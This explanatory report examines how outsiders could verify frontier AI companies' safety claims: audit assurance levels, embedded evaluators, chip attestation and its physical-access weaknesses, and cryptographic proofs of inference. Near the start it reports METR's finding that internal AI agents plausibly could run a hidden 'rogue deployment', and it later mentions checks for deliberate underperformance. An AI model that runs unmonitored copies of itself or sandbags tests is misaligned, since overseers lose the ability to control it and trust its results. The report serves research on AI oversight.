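A check on the public product leaves out, for example, how a company uses AI internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. Attestation reports from the servers behind the public products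 would not have led anyone to that conclusion.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because three weeks of testing cannot support the same conclusions as three years inside a company. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, and the dates are those they thought feasible as of January 2026.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
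|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Also samples of training and test logs, and models with every safeguard removed | Also the weights and training data | Also tamper-evident logs from the whole infrastructure |
| Access to the company | Selected documents and a few key staff | Records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | The same for several separate teams, plus surprise inspections |
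| Assumption about deception | The company's statements are largely true | The company may be careless but is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company may hide things, but the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | A company with ample resources will take every chance to cheat |
| Cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
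| Feasible | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system, running private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and looking for obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. This will miss abilities that appear only after skilled prompting, models the company never mentions and anything it hides. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level. For that review, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a 2026 report by Anthropic, drew on similar material, all of it supplied by Anthropic, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

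An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and reads release checklists and records of disputes that went to senior management. The auditor also interviews people in several departments to check whether they follow the written policy. Such an audit should catch negligence and cherry-picked test results. It can still miss problems in anything the auditor did not sample, and it cannot rule out a secret training run.

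An AAL-3 audit covers everything the company does. Several audit firms follow training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, and someone other than the company must pay them. The auditors also account for how the company uses its computing power, partly with cryptographic records of training, so they should detect a large undeclared run. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high, because the company might have compromised the monitoring equipment or someone might have tampered with the chips before delivery.

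AAL-4 borrows from arms control and could be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. It adds hardware attestation to the auditor's methods, and it would reward employees who report undeclared computing. Auditors would also take some of the chips apart, which destroys them, to look for tampering. The aim is to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, and copies of a model running with the safeguards removed.

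Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that "leading" might mean any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They do not say which companies should face the two higher levels, because they think the choice depends on too many factors to settle yet.

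### Where the chips come in

Brundage and colleagues use "attestation" for evidence of very different strength, from a company's written assurances about how it trained its models (at AAL-1) to signed reports from hardware (at AAL-4). They want the hardware evidence for cases where an auditor can no longer trust any paperwork, and they expect it to work alongside inspections and interviews.

In January 2026 they called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and the dates in the table assume large investments starting soon. The closest they cite to a working example is a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used shielded Nvidia H100 processors so that neither had to reveal its secrets during an evaluation. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. They also want independent teams to try to forge attestations before anyone depends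 on them.

Completeness is one of three problems that they say block the higher levels, along with continuous monitoring and showing auditors enough without exposing secrets. Completeness is hard to establish because an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and the servers would still report the same software. They suggest addressing this partly with technical measures, such as better accounting for computing power, and partly by paying whistleblowers. For continuous monitoring, they suggest giving auditors a permanent desk in the company.

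Some proposed techniques would reduce the auditor's role. A data diode, which lets data out of a building but not in, could continuously signal that a data centre is still serving the audited model. Zero-knowledge proofs, if they become fast enough, could let a company prove certain facts about its data or model without a trusted third party. Both techniques work only for statements specified in advance, whereas an auditor can follow up an odd remark in an interview. Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors must be free to change the scope of an audit as they go.

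### One claim, checked at each level

Brundage and colleagues' lists of methods suggest roughly the following checks for the claim "the deployed model is the one that passed our safety tests", though they do not work through this case themselves.

| Level | What the auditor would inspect | What an attestation report could replace |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The test results, and a written statement that the tested version is the one in service | The written statement |
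| AAL-2 | A sample of the tests, run again; the release checklist; answers from the public service, compared statistically with the tested model's | The statistical comparison, and the interview in which an engineer says which file went live |
| AAL-3 | The weights in use, live deployment records, and the release decision as managers make it | Deployment records that come from the company's own software |
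| AAL-4 | Signed reports from the servers, the chips themselves, and the data centre on an unannounced visit | Nothing further, because the reports are already part of the audit |

The gain is clearest at AAL-2. Suppose the company sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model and a single answer is enough to tell the two models apart. An auditor who sends 50 requests has a 61% chance of missing the switch (0.99 to the power of 50) and needs about 300 requests to reduce that chance to 5%. Real comparisons are harder, because one answer is rarely conclusive and the company may recognise the auditor's account and always give it the right model. Brundage and colleagues add that there has been little research on whether outsiders can detect a changed system prompt or filter by sending requests. If the servers measure the weights and settings and report their hashes, the auditor can instead compare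 these with the hashes of the tested system, and users can do the same whenever they connect.

This suggests that hardware evidence could be useful well below AAL-4. A company that already serves its models from TEEs could give an AAL-1 auditor matching hashes at little extra cost. A cheap audit would then include one strong finding, at least about the servers that sent reports.

However, the hashes would leave most of the claim unexamined. If the model failed its safety test, then passed on a second attempt after managers lowered the pass mark, every hash would still match and the claim would be literally true. An auditor would find the problem in the minutes of the release meeting, or by asking the person who ran the first test. The auditor would also ask about models that the claim doesn't mention, such as an internal version that nobody tested.

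Outsiders can verify a chip's signature but not an auditor's findings, because the public would usually see only a summary of the audit while the evidence stayed confidential. The value of that summary depends on the auditor's competence and independence, and most of the objections concern one or the other.

### Daily changes, paid auditors and a shortage of experts

Companies change their AI systems so often that an audit's findings may be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues accept this and propose checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, look at training runs and releases when they happen, and leave filters and settings to automated monitoring. Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after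 any material change. But nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change, and most of the monitoring is part of AAL-3, so the problem largely remains for an AAL-1 audit of a service that changes every week.

Past scandals support the objection about money. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They would forbid payment that depends on the result, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between auditor and client. They also want a non-profit body to audit the auditors, under standards that the government approves. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since Enron. A common rule elsewhere limits each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage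 and colleagues doubt that this would work for frontier AI because there are so few companies, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without involving the client.

Refusing the client's money does not make an auditor fully independent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the non-profit accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. A company that dislikes a report can decline to renew that access. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that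 some critics draw the same comparison with accounting and conclude that only state regulation would be enough.

Qualified people are scarce, and strict independence rules make them scarcer, because many experts on frontier AI have worked for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. They would also train academic researchers, create professional certificates, and combine specialist testers with large accounting or security firms. An auditor is usually far poorer than the company it examines and might avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, so they also suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. These measures seem sensible, but training people takes years, and Brundage and colleagues hoped for AAL-2 audits by mid-2026.

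Giving more auditors deep access would also create more places where secrets could leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the pace of improvement, and pledged to have independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access.

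Anthropic named its first partner within a week. The Straits Times reports that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models. It also reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators who have no other significant business with the companies and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. Even if the Accenture deal meets both conditions, Accenture has a reason to avoid upsetting a client that gives it so much work.

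The arrangement with METR goes further. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. This arrangement is the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators have a narrow task and need approval to publish.

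Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners. The arrangement resembles AAL-3 in that it gives evaluators access to staff and internal systems, but it falls short because AAL-3 requires full access to the models and the authority to examine anything.

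OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord on AI. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

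In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, with Apollo's team of six staying for four months and Transluce's first assessment lasting six weeks. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak to only some of the staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the kind of claim for which Brundage and colleagues think outsiders most need an auditor.

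Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. For example, if an employee told Apollo that managers ignored a failed test, but no document confirmed it and OpenAI refused to attest to it, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

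## The case against relying on chips that the certified company controls

Evaluators inside OpenAI or Anthropic depend on the company for documents, interviews and, in some cases, permission to publish. A signed report from a chip gives them evidence that the company cannot edit without breaking the signature. Sceptics object that the chip sits in the company's own building, where staff can open it and outsiders may never see it.

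Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers such as a hospital that rents a server and wants to keep its patients' records from the cloud provider's administrators. The hospital and the provider are separate organisations, and the provider would lose business if it cheated. In certification, by contrast, the company under examination may own the server, the software and the model, and the people who need protection are outside the company. Gloria Z describes a harder case, an international treaty on AI, in which the adversary is a state that wants to train a forbidden model in secret. The state may have had sole control of the chips before inspectors arrived, and it may have leverage over the company that made them.

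How much a signed report is worth therefore depends on who might want to falsify it:

| Adversary | What might go wrong | Physical access to the chips | What attestation contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operator | Staff deploy the wrong model version or skip a security update | Yes, but no wish to abuse it | The hashes or version numbers fail to match, which exposes the mistake |
| Dishonest company | Managers serve a model that failed its tests and keep the certificate | Yes, at any time and with the guards' cooperation | Editing a log is no longer enough; someone has to defeat the hardware |
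| Insider | An employee steals the weights or alters the service without the managers' knowledge | Perhaps briefly, past guards and colleagues | The shielding blocks most routes open to a software administrator |
| State | A government trains or runs a model that a treaty forbids | Yes, possibly for years before any inspection | Little by itself; inspectors would need other evidence to compare with the reports |

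Confidential computing was designed for threats much like the careless operator and the insider. Its protection against the other two depends entirely on how hard it is to extract a signing key from a genuine chip.

### What physical access makes possible

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers obtained attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server chips and produced false reports that verifiers accepted as genuine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the attack also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

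A verifier who follows all the usual steps would find nothing wrong with such a report. On these chips, memory encryption does not defeat an attacker with physical access, contrary to what Schnabl and colleagues expected.

SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both responded with advisories saying that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their threat models. This position is reasonable if the customer is a tenant who relies on the cloud provider to guard the servers, but it leaves a certifier without the manufacturer's support when the company being certified has physical access to the chips. An engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, writes in the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that Intel cannot repair the weakness with a processor update and that AMD plans no firmware fix. Unlike most software flaws,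 which makers can patch, this weakness lasts as long as the chip stays in service, so a certification scheme that starts with today's servers would have to accept it for years.

Some blockchain networks had already been relying on chips in strangers' hands, letting anyone contribute a server whose hardware passed attestation. The Ritual engineer reviewed their responses to the 2025 results and found that every network that published one either already restricted who could run a server or began to do so. These networks are in a similar position to a certifier, because they need protection from the machine's owner.

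### Guards, and a signature for custody

The main reply is that hardly anyone can get near the chips. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and the Ritual engineer describes Amazon's and Microsoft's as comparable. To tamper with a server, an insider would need help from several people, any of whom might report it. The engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before leaving for Apple. Glaze argues that a cloud company would be foolish to order staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

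This argument is good when an AI developer rents its servers from an independent cloud, but much weaker when the developer runs its own data centre, because the guards then work for the managers who would order the cheating. A whistleblower could still expose them, but the managers would need only a small team, and each member might find it easier to justify misreporting the company's own model than stealing a customer's data. A state can also punish anyone who talks. Even an honest cloud provider may have to cooperate with a government in silence. The engineer notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer.

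The guards only help an outsider who knows that they are protecting the chip, which an ordinary attestation report does not show. The engineer distinguishes three things that people often conflate: memory shielding, software measurement, and custody, meaning who physically controls the machine and whether they protect it from tampering. Chip makers supply the first two, but someone else has to provide a signed statement about custody.

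Intel has published a standard, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, for operators to state which platforms they control. Each Intel attestation report already contains an identifier for the platform that produced it. The operator signs a statement that it controls the platform with that identifier. The verifier checks the signature and compares the identifier with the one in the report. If the operator suspects that someone has taken a key, it can reset the platform, which then gets a new identifier. A false report with the old identifier will fail a check against an up-to-date list of endorsements.

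When the essay was written, Intel had not released the tools for this, and operators had to distribute the statement themselves as a separate file. Intel has described a later version that would put the statement inside the attestation report, and the engineer expects operators to wait for that version before investing. AMD had announced nothing equivalent.

The large clouds differ in what they vouch for. The comparison below follows the engineer's assessment, written some months after the 2025 results:

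| Service | Who vouches that the machine is in its cloud | What the customer still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | AWS, with one signature covering both the software and the custody | AWS itself, including any employee with physical access |
| Azure confidential virtual machines | Microsoft, through a certificate for each machine's virtual security chip | That the Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system matches its published source code |
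| Google confidential virtual machines | Nobody | That the machine is in Google's cloud at all, and that Google's unpublished firmware code is harmless |
| Google Confidential Space, a managed service for packaged applications | Google, through a signed token | Google's own verification service |

Google was reportedly working on a way to tie reports to its own machines, perhaps by the middle of the year. The engineer thinks Google could end up with the strongest combination of the three clouds, because it uses Intel's standard reports and could easily add Intel's endorsement. For now, the engineer concludes, customers of all three have to trust the operator.

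Custody statements help a certifier only if the signer is independent of the company being examined. Suppose an AI developer rents 1,000 servers and the cloud provider signs a list of their identifiers. A false report made with a chip in the developer's own laboratory would carry an identifier that is not on the list. If the developer owns the data centre, however, it signs the list itself and can include the chip whose key it has taken.

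An auditor could sign instead, after inspecting the machines. Proof of Cloud, an alliance that includes several blockchain projects, uses a similar method in which human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. They have to do this for each processor, and the engineer doubts that the method will scale. A certifier checking tens of thousands of chips would have the same difficulty, and would also need seals or cameras to show that nobody had touched the machines since the visit.

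Another option is to have several independent operators run the same model on the same input, since one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result. But each operator would hold a copy of the weights, and the engineer points out that every additional holder of a secret is another place it can leak from. Developers of closed models are unlikely to accept that risk.

Custody statements also do not necessarily establish where an answer came from. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that commercial AI services' regional records show where the service admitted and routed a request, but do not identify the hardware that processed it.

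### Twenty mechanisms and a hostile operator

Ansari examined twenty ways of governing AI models in use. Six monitor a service, for example by counting the tokens each customer uses. Seven verify claims about it, and these include TEE attestation and cryptographic proofs. The other seven enforce limits, such as output filters and off-switches. Ansari rated how ready each one is, using the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon:

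| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token counts, output filters, signatures on tool calls |
| Near-term (2–3 years) | 2 | TEE attestation of a model's answers |
| Requires research and development (5–10 years) | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs; a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider has the underlying technology in production, not that a regulator could rely on it. TEE attestation does not meet this definition because none of the four providers offers it through its model API, although the chips and cloud services exist.

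A second rater independently judged seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, with the second rater more cautious both times. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Ansari acknowledges that seven ratings are too few for a precise estimate.

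Ansari then rated each mechanism against adversaries of low, medium and high capability in four roles. Two of the roles are the user, who might try to get round a filter, and the deployer, who runs the model and might lie about it. These are the numbers of mechanisms, out of twenty, that Ansari considers adequate:

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
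| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The mechanisms were mostly built to protect a provider from its customers, and they do much less to protect anyone from the provider. Ansari rates seventeen of them inadequate against a state that deploys a model, and three partly effective: TEE attestation, signatures on tool calls (a model's requests to outside programs) and rate limits. The main reason is that a state can run the model on its own infrastructure, where a commercial platform's logs, filters and quotas do not apply.

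The overall finding is convincing, but several of the individual ratings are questionable. The second rater checked only readiness, so the ratings against adversaries are one person's judgement. TEE attestation is rated adequate against a medium-capability deployer but not against a low-capability one, which is hard to make sense of. Ansari marks it down against states because a state might compromise the chip maker's keys or attestation infrastructure. But the researchers in 2025 were academics with no help from the chip makers, so a well-funded company with physical access could presumably do what they did. The "adequate" rating against a medium-capability deployer therefore looks too generous.

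The signatures on tool calls have another weakness as evidence for certification, because the AI provider makes them with its own key. They can expose tampering by a reseller or a customer, but if the provider is the company being examined, its signature is no better evidence than its own claims.

Ansari's rating of zero-knowledge proofs as "inadequate" against a state is probably too low. Ansari gives that rating because no provider offers them yet, which concerns their readiness. Owning the hardware would not help a state forge a proof.

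### Chips designed to resist their owners

Some critics of today's TEEs would still use hardware evidence but would replace the hardware. The most restrictive option Gloria Z mentions is a chip with a model's weights fixed in the silicon, so it can run only that model. But developers release new models every few months, and each would need a new chip.

In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a more adaptable design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would have a second processor that checks the chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. The design would be open to inspection, and the parties to an agreement could update the rules as the technology changed. Unlike TEEs, flexHEGs are designed from the start to resist attacks by the chip's owner.

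Open designs partly address the worry about hidden flaws. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security components, some of which have gone into commercial products. Gloria Z notes that manufacturing remains opaque, so an inspector who has read the design still needs to confirm that the factory followed it. Another approach under research is for the chip not to store its signing key, but to regenerate it when needed from tiny physical variations in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy.

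The main drawback is how long this would take. The Ritual engineer describes the research on such signing chips as a four-year programme and says a complete open TEE still needs a feasibility study before anyone can build it. AI companies would then have to replace their existing chips or add the new hardware to them. Commercial demand may not pay for this. Gloria Z expects customers' desire for privacy to fund a good deal of work on TEEs, but points out that a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile state. Governments would probably have to require the extra protection or pay for it.

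Tamper resistance makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. A state could buy many copies of the same chip and practise on them for years. Gloria Z is more hopeful and thinks the many security problems of TEEs can be fixed, though there is no settled solution to the problem that everyone must trust the chip makers' keys.

### Proofs that do not depend on the hardware

A cryptographic proof of inference does not depend on who controls the hardware, because owning the computer does not make a false proof easier to produce. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that it cannot later match to different weights. When the model answers a question, the company records the intermediate values of the computation and proves that they satisfy the model's equations. Anyone with the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof can check the result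 without the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

The checker does far less computation than the model did. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a technique called sumcheck among the main building blocks. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. Sumcheck lets a prover convince a checker that a sum is right without the checker adding up the terms.

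Suppose the terms are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the prover claims that they total 17. Both sides treat the terms as the values of a formula at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1:

f(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + xy

1. The prover adds the y = 0 and y = 1 versions of the formula and sends the result, g(x) = 5 + 7x. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 12 = 17, then picks a random value for x, say 3, and works out g(3) = 26.
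2. The prover sets x to 3 and sends h(y) = 11 + 4y. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 15 = 26, then picks a random value for y, say 2, and works out h(2) = 19.
3. The checker compares this with the original formula at the same point: f(3, 2) = 2 + 9 + 2 + 6 = 19.

A prover who claimed 18 would have to send a different first line, such as 5 + 8x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value. The prover then has to defend that value in the next round, and the mismatch is exposed at the end. Real systems choose x and y from so many possible numbers that the chance that a false claim will pass is negligible. A sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds. In the last step, the prover uses the commitment to show that the final value is correct, so the checker never needs the whole formula.

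The prover has to do much more work. Xia and colleagues explain that proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas AI chips get their speed from approximate arithmetic with few digits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning, on a model with seven billion weights, takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which the prover has to process one layer at a time.

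Proving times have nevertheless fallen quickly. The 13 minutes per answer that Asokan quotes is about what an earlier system, zkLLM, needed for 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic and collaborators at three other institutions built one, FlashProve, which Help Net Security describes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other and compares the two.

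| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion weights |
| Proving time compared with running the model | About 72 times the GPU time; 94 times at the heaviest load | 41–50 times |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
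| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106–477 MiB |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | 19–56 seconds |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including the random choice of words |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program, as it reads prompts, while Solberg compared Sable with a serving program built for the same whole-number model. After adjusting for model size, Solberg estimates that the two systems take about the same time, except on models of Maverick's type, where FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on Maverick. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve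 needs about nine seconds.

An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, since no company is likely to multiply its GPU use by 70 to prove them all. As with the statistical comparison of answers, a sample of about 300 would very probably catch a company that diverts 1% of requests to a cheaper model. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so 300 proofs would cost about $19. Even for a model that cost a hundred times as much to prove, the total would be under $2,000, compared with the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most basic audit. The company would have to commit to all its answers before it learned which ones the auditor had chosen, and any answer it could not prove would count against it.

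This plan requires the company to serve the whole-number version of its model, because ordinary inference gives slightly different results. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from conventional inference matched FlashProve's version at every position. This is unsurprising, since FlashProve's preferred next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% or more of positions in tests that Solberg cites. If positions are independent, a 100-token reply has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching throughout. An honest company that kept its usual software would therefore fail the audit.

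The switch to whole numbers also reduces accuracy somewhat. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. But its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, a loss that many customers might accept.

Secrecy is harder to guarantee. Solberg calculates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 Sable proofs, and recommends Sable for open models and for auditors. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Infobae adds that how long a proof takes might reveal something about the weights. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens also rules out most long conversations and nearly all work by AI agents. Anthropic has published it as a research prototype and, according to Ticong, has announced no plans to use it in its commercial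 services.

Proving that training was done as claimed is much further from being practical. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light fine-tuning, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a developer that spent $100 million on a training run would need $100 billion to prove it.

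## What attested AI services in use today prove

Cryptographic proofs of a model's answers are still prototypes, but several companies already serve AI models from attested hardware to protect users' privacy. A WhatsApp user who wants an AI summary of unread messages may not want Meta to read them, and a bank may want the same privacy for its contracts. The user's software therefore checks an attestation report before it sends anything, and does not connect if the server is running unfamiliar software. A regulator would instead want the same kind of report to show that the model behind the service is the one that passed its safety tests.

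Legal risk adds to the demand for privacy, because a company that never holds readable copies of user chats cannot hand them over in a lawsuit. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* mentions a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats.

### One request, step by step

Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. The customer runs a small program, the proxy, on its own network, and all requests go through it. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two versions of the procedure. On servers with AMD processors, it works like this:

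1. When the server starts, the hardware measures the firmware, the kernel, the program that runs the model and the policy that limits what else may run. The confidential virtual machine also creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The proxy downloads the list of approved measurements from a public repository. It installs the list only if the signature shows that it came from the official release process and that the release appears in Rekor, a public transparency log. The website hosting the list could withhold it but could not forge it.
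3. The proxy sends the server a nonce. The server returns its CPU and GPU evidence together with the public key, which the signed report covers.
4. The proxy checks the CPU evidence against AMD's certificates. It sends the GPU evidence to Nvidia, whose service compares it with Nvidia's own reference values and signs a verdict. If anything fails to match the approved list, the proxy refuses the connection.
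5. The proxy encrypts the prompt with the server's public key. Cohere's load balancer can pass the message to a server but cannot read it.
6. The server decrypts the prompt inside the protected memory, runs the model and encrypts the answer, which the proxy decrypts. The response comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check.

On servers with Intel processors, Intel's attestation service checks the attestation evidence and issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes. A customer who doubts the service can ask Intel for evidence that the service's own components were running unmodified code in SGX enclaves.

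The AMD version requires little trust from the customer because the check runs on the customer's own machine. But Cohere wrote the proxy, so a careful customer would want to read its code or replace it. The customer also has to trust the software inside the virtual machine, which can read every prompt. Cohere says this software is open source and builds reproducibly.

Cohere's list of measured components does not include the model's weights. This is the main gap for certification, but it matters little for privacy, since the same software would keep the prompt just as secret if it ran a different model.

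### How the services differ

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the user's device, including some made to Siri. Google's Private AI Compute does something similar for Google's devices. Tinfoil, a start-up, rents out open models on attested servers. The table lists each service's main features, mostly as its operator describes them, and shows Apple's design as of its 2024 launch.

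| Service | Hardware | What the operator measures | Who checks the report | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | The server's operating system and programs | The user's device, against a public log | Software images and part of the source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google's AI chips, with AMD processors | The server software | The user's device | Neither source code nor binaries |
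| WhatsApp Private Processing | AMD processors, Nvidia GPUs | The virtual machine's image; a log also covers prompts | The WhatsApp app | Two published security reviews |
| Tinfoil | AMD or Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs | The virtual machine's image and configuration | The customer's software, against a public log | Source code |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | AMD or Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs | Firmware, kernel, serving program, container policy, GPU firmware and driver | The customer's proxy with Nvidia's help, or Intel's service | Source code and reproducible builds, according to Cohere |

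The last column matters most to a certifier. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open serving system on standard TEEs, points out that Google's assurances are hard to verify because outsiders cannot inspect the software.

Tinfoil and Cohere are in a better position, though publishing code does not guarantee that anyone competent has read it. WhatsApp's service has had the most thorough public examination of the five, which showed how a service can produce valid reports while running unmeasured code.

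### What reviewers found in WhatsApp's design

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that no one except the people in a conversation, "not even Meta or WhatsApp", can access the messages. Meta then hired two security firms to test the design before launch.

Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks on its review, which included a check of Meta's fixes. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. The firm explains several of them in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Four of the high-severity findings concern the attestation procedure directly:

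| Flaw | How an attacker could use it | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded environment variables, a kind of software setting, after the measurement | A Meta insider sets a variable that makes the server load extra code, which copies every message | Allow only harmless characters and reject known dangerous variables |
| The measurement left out the ACPI tables, which tell the operating system what hardware is present | The hypervisor invents a device that has permission to read protected memory | Check signatures on the tables at start-up, so that tampering changes the measurement |
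| The app believed the firmware's own account of its version | Old, compromised firmware claims to be up to date | Read the version from AMD's signed certificate and set a minimum |
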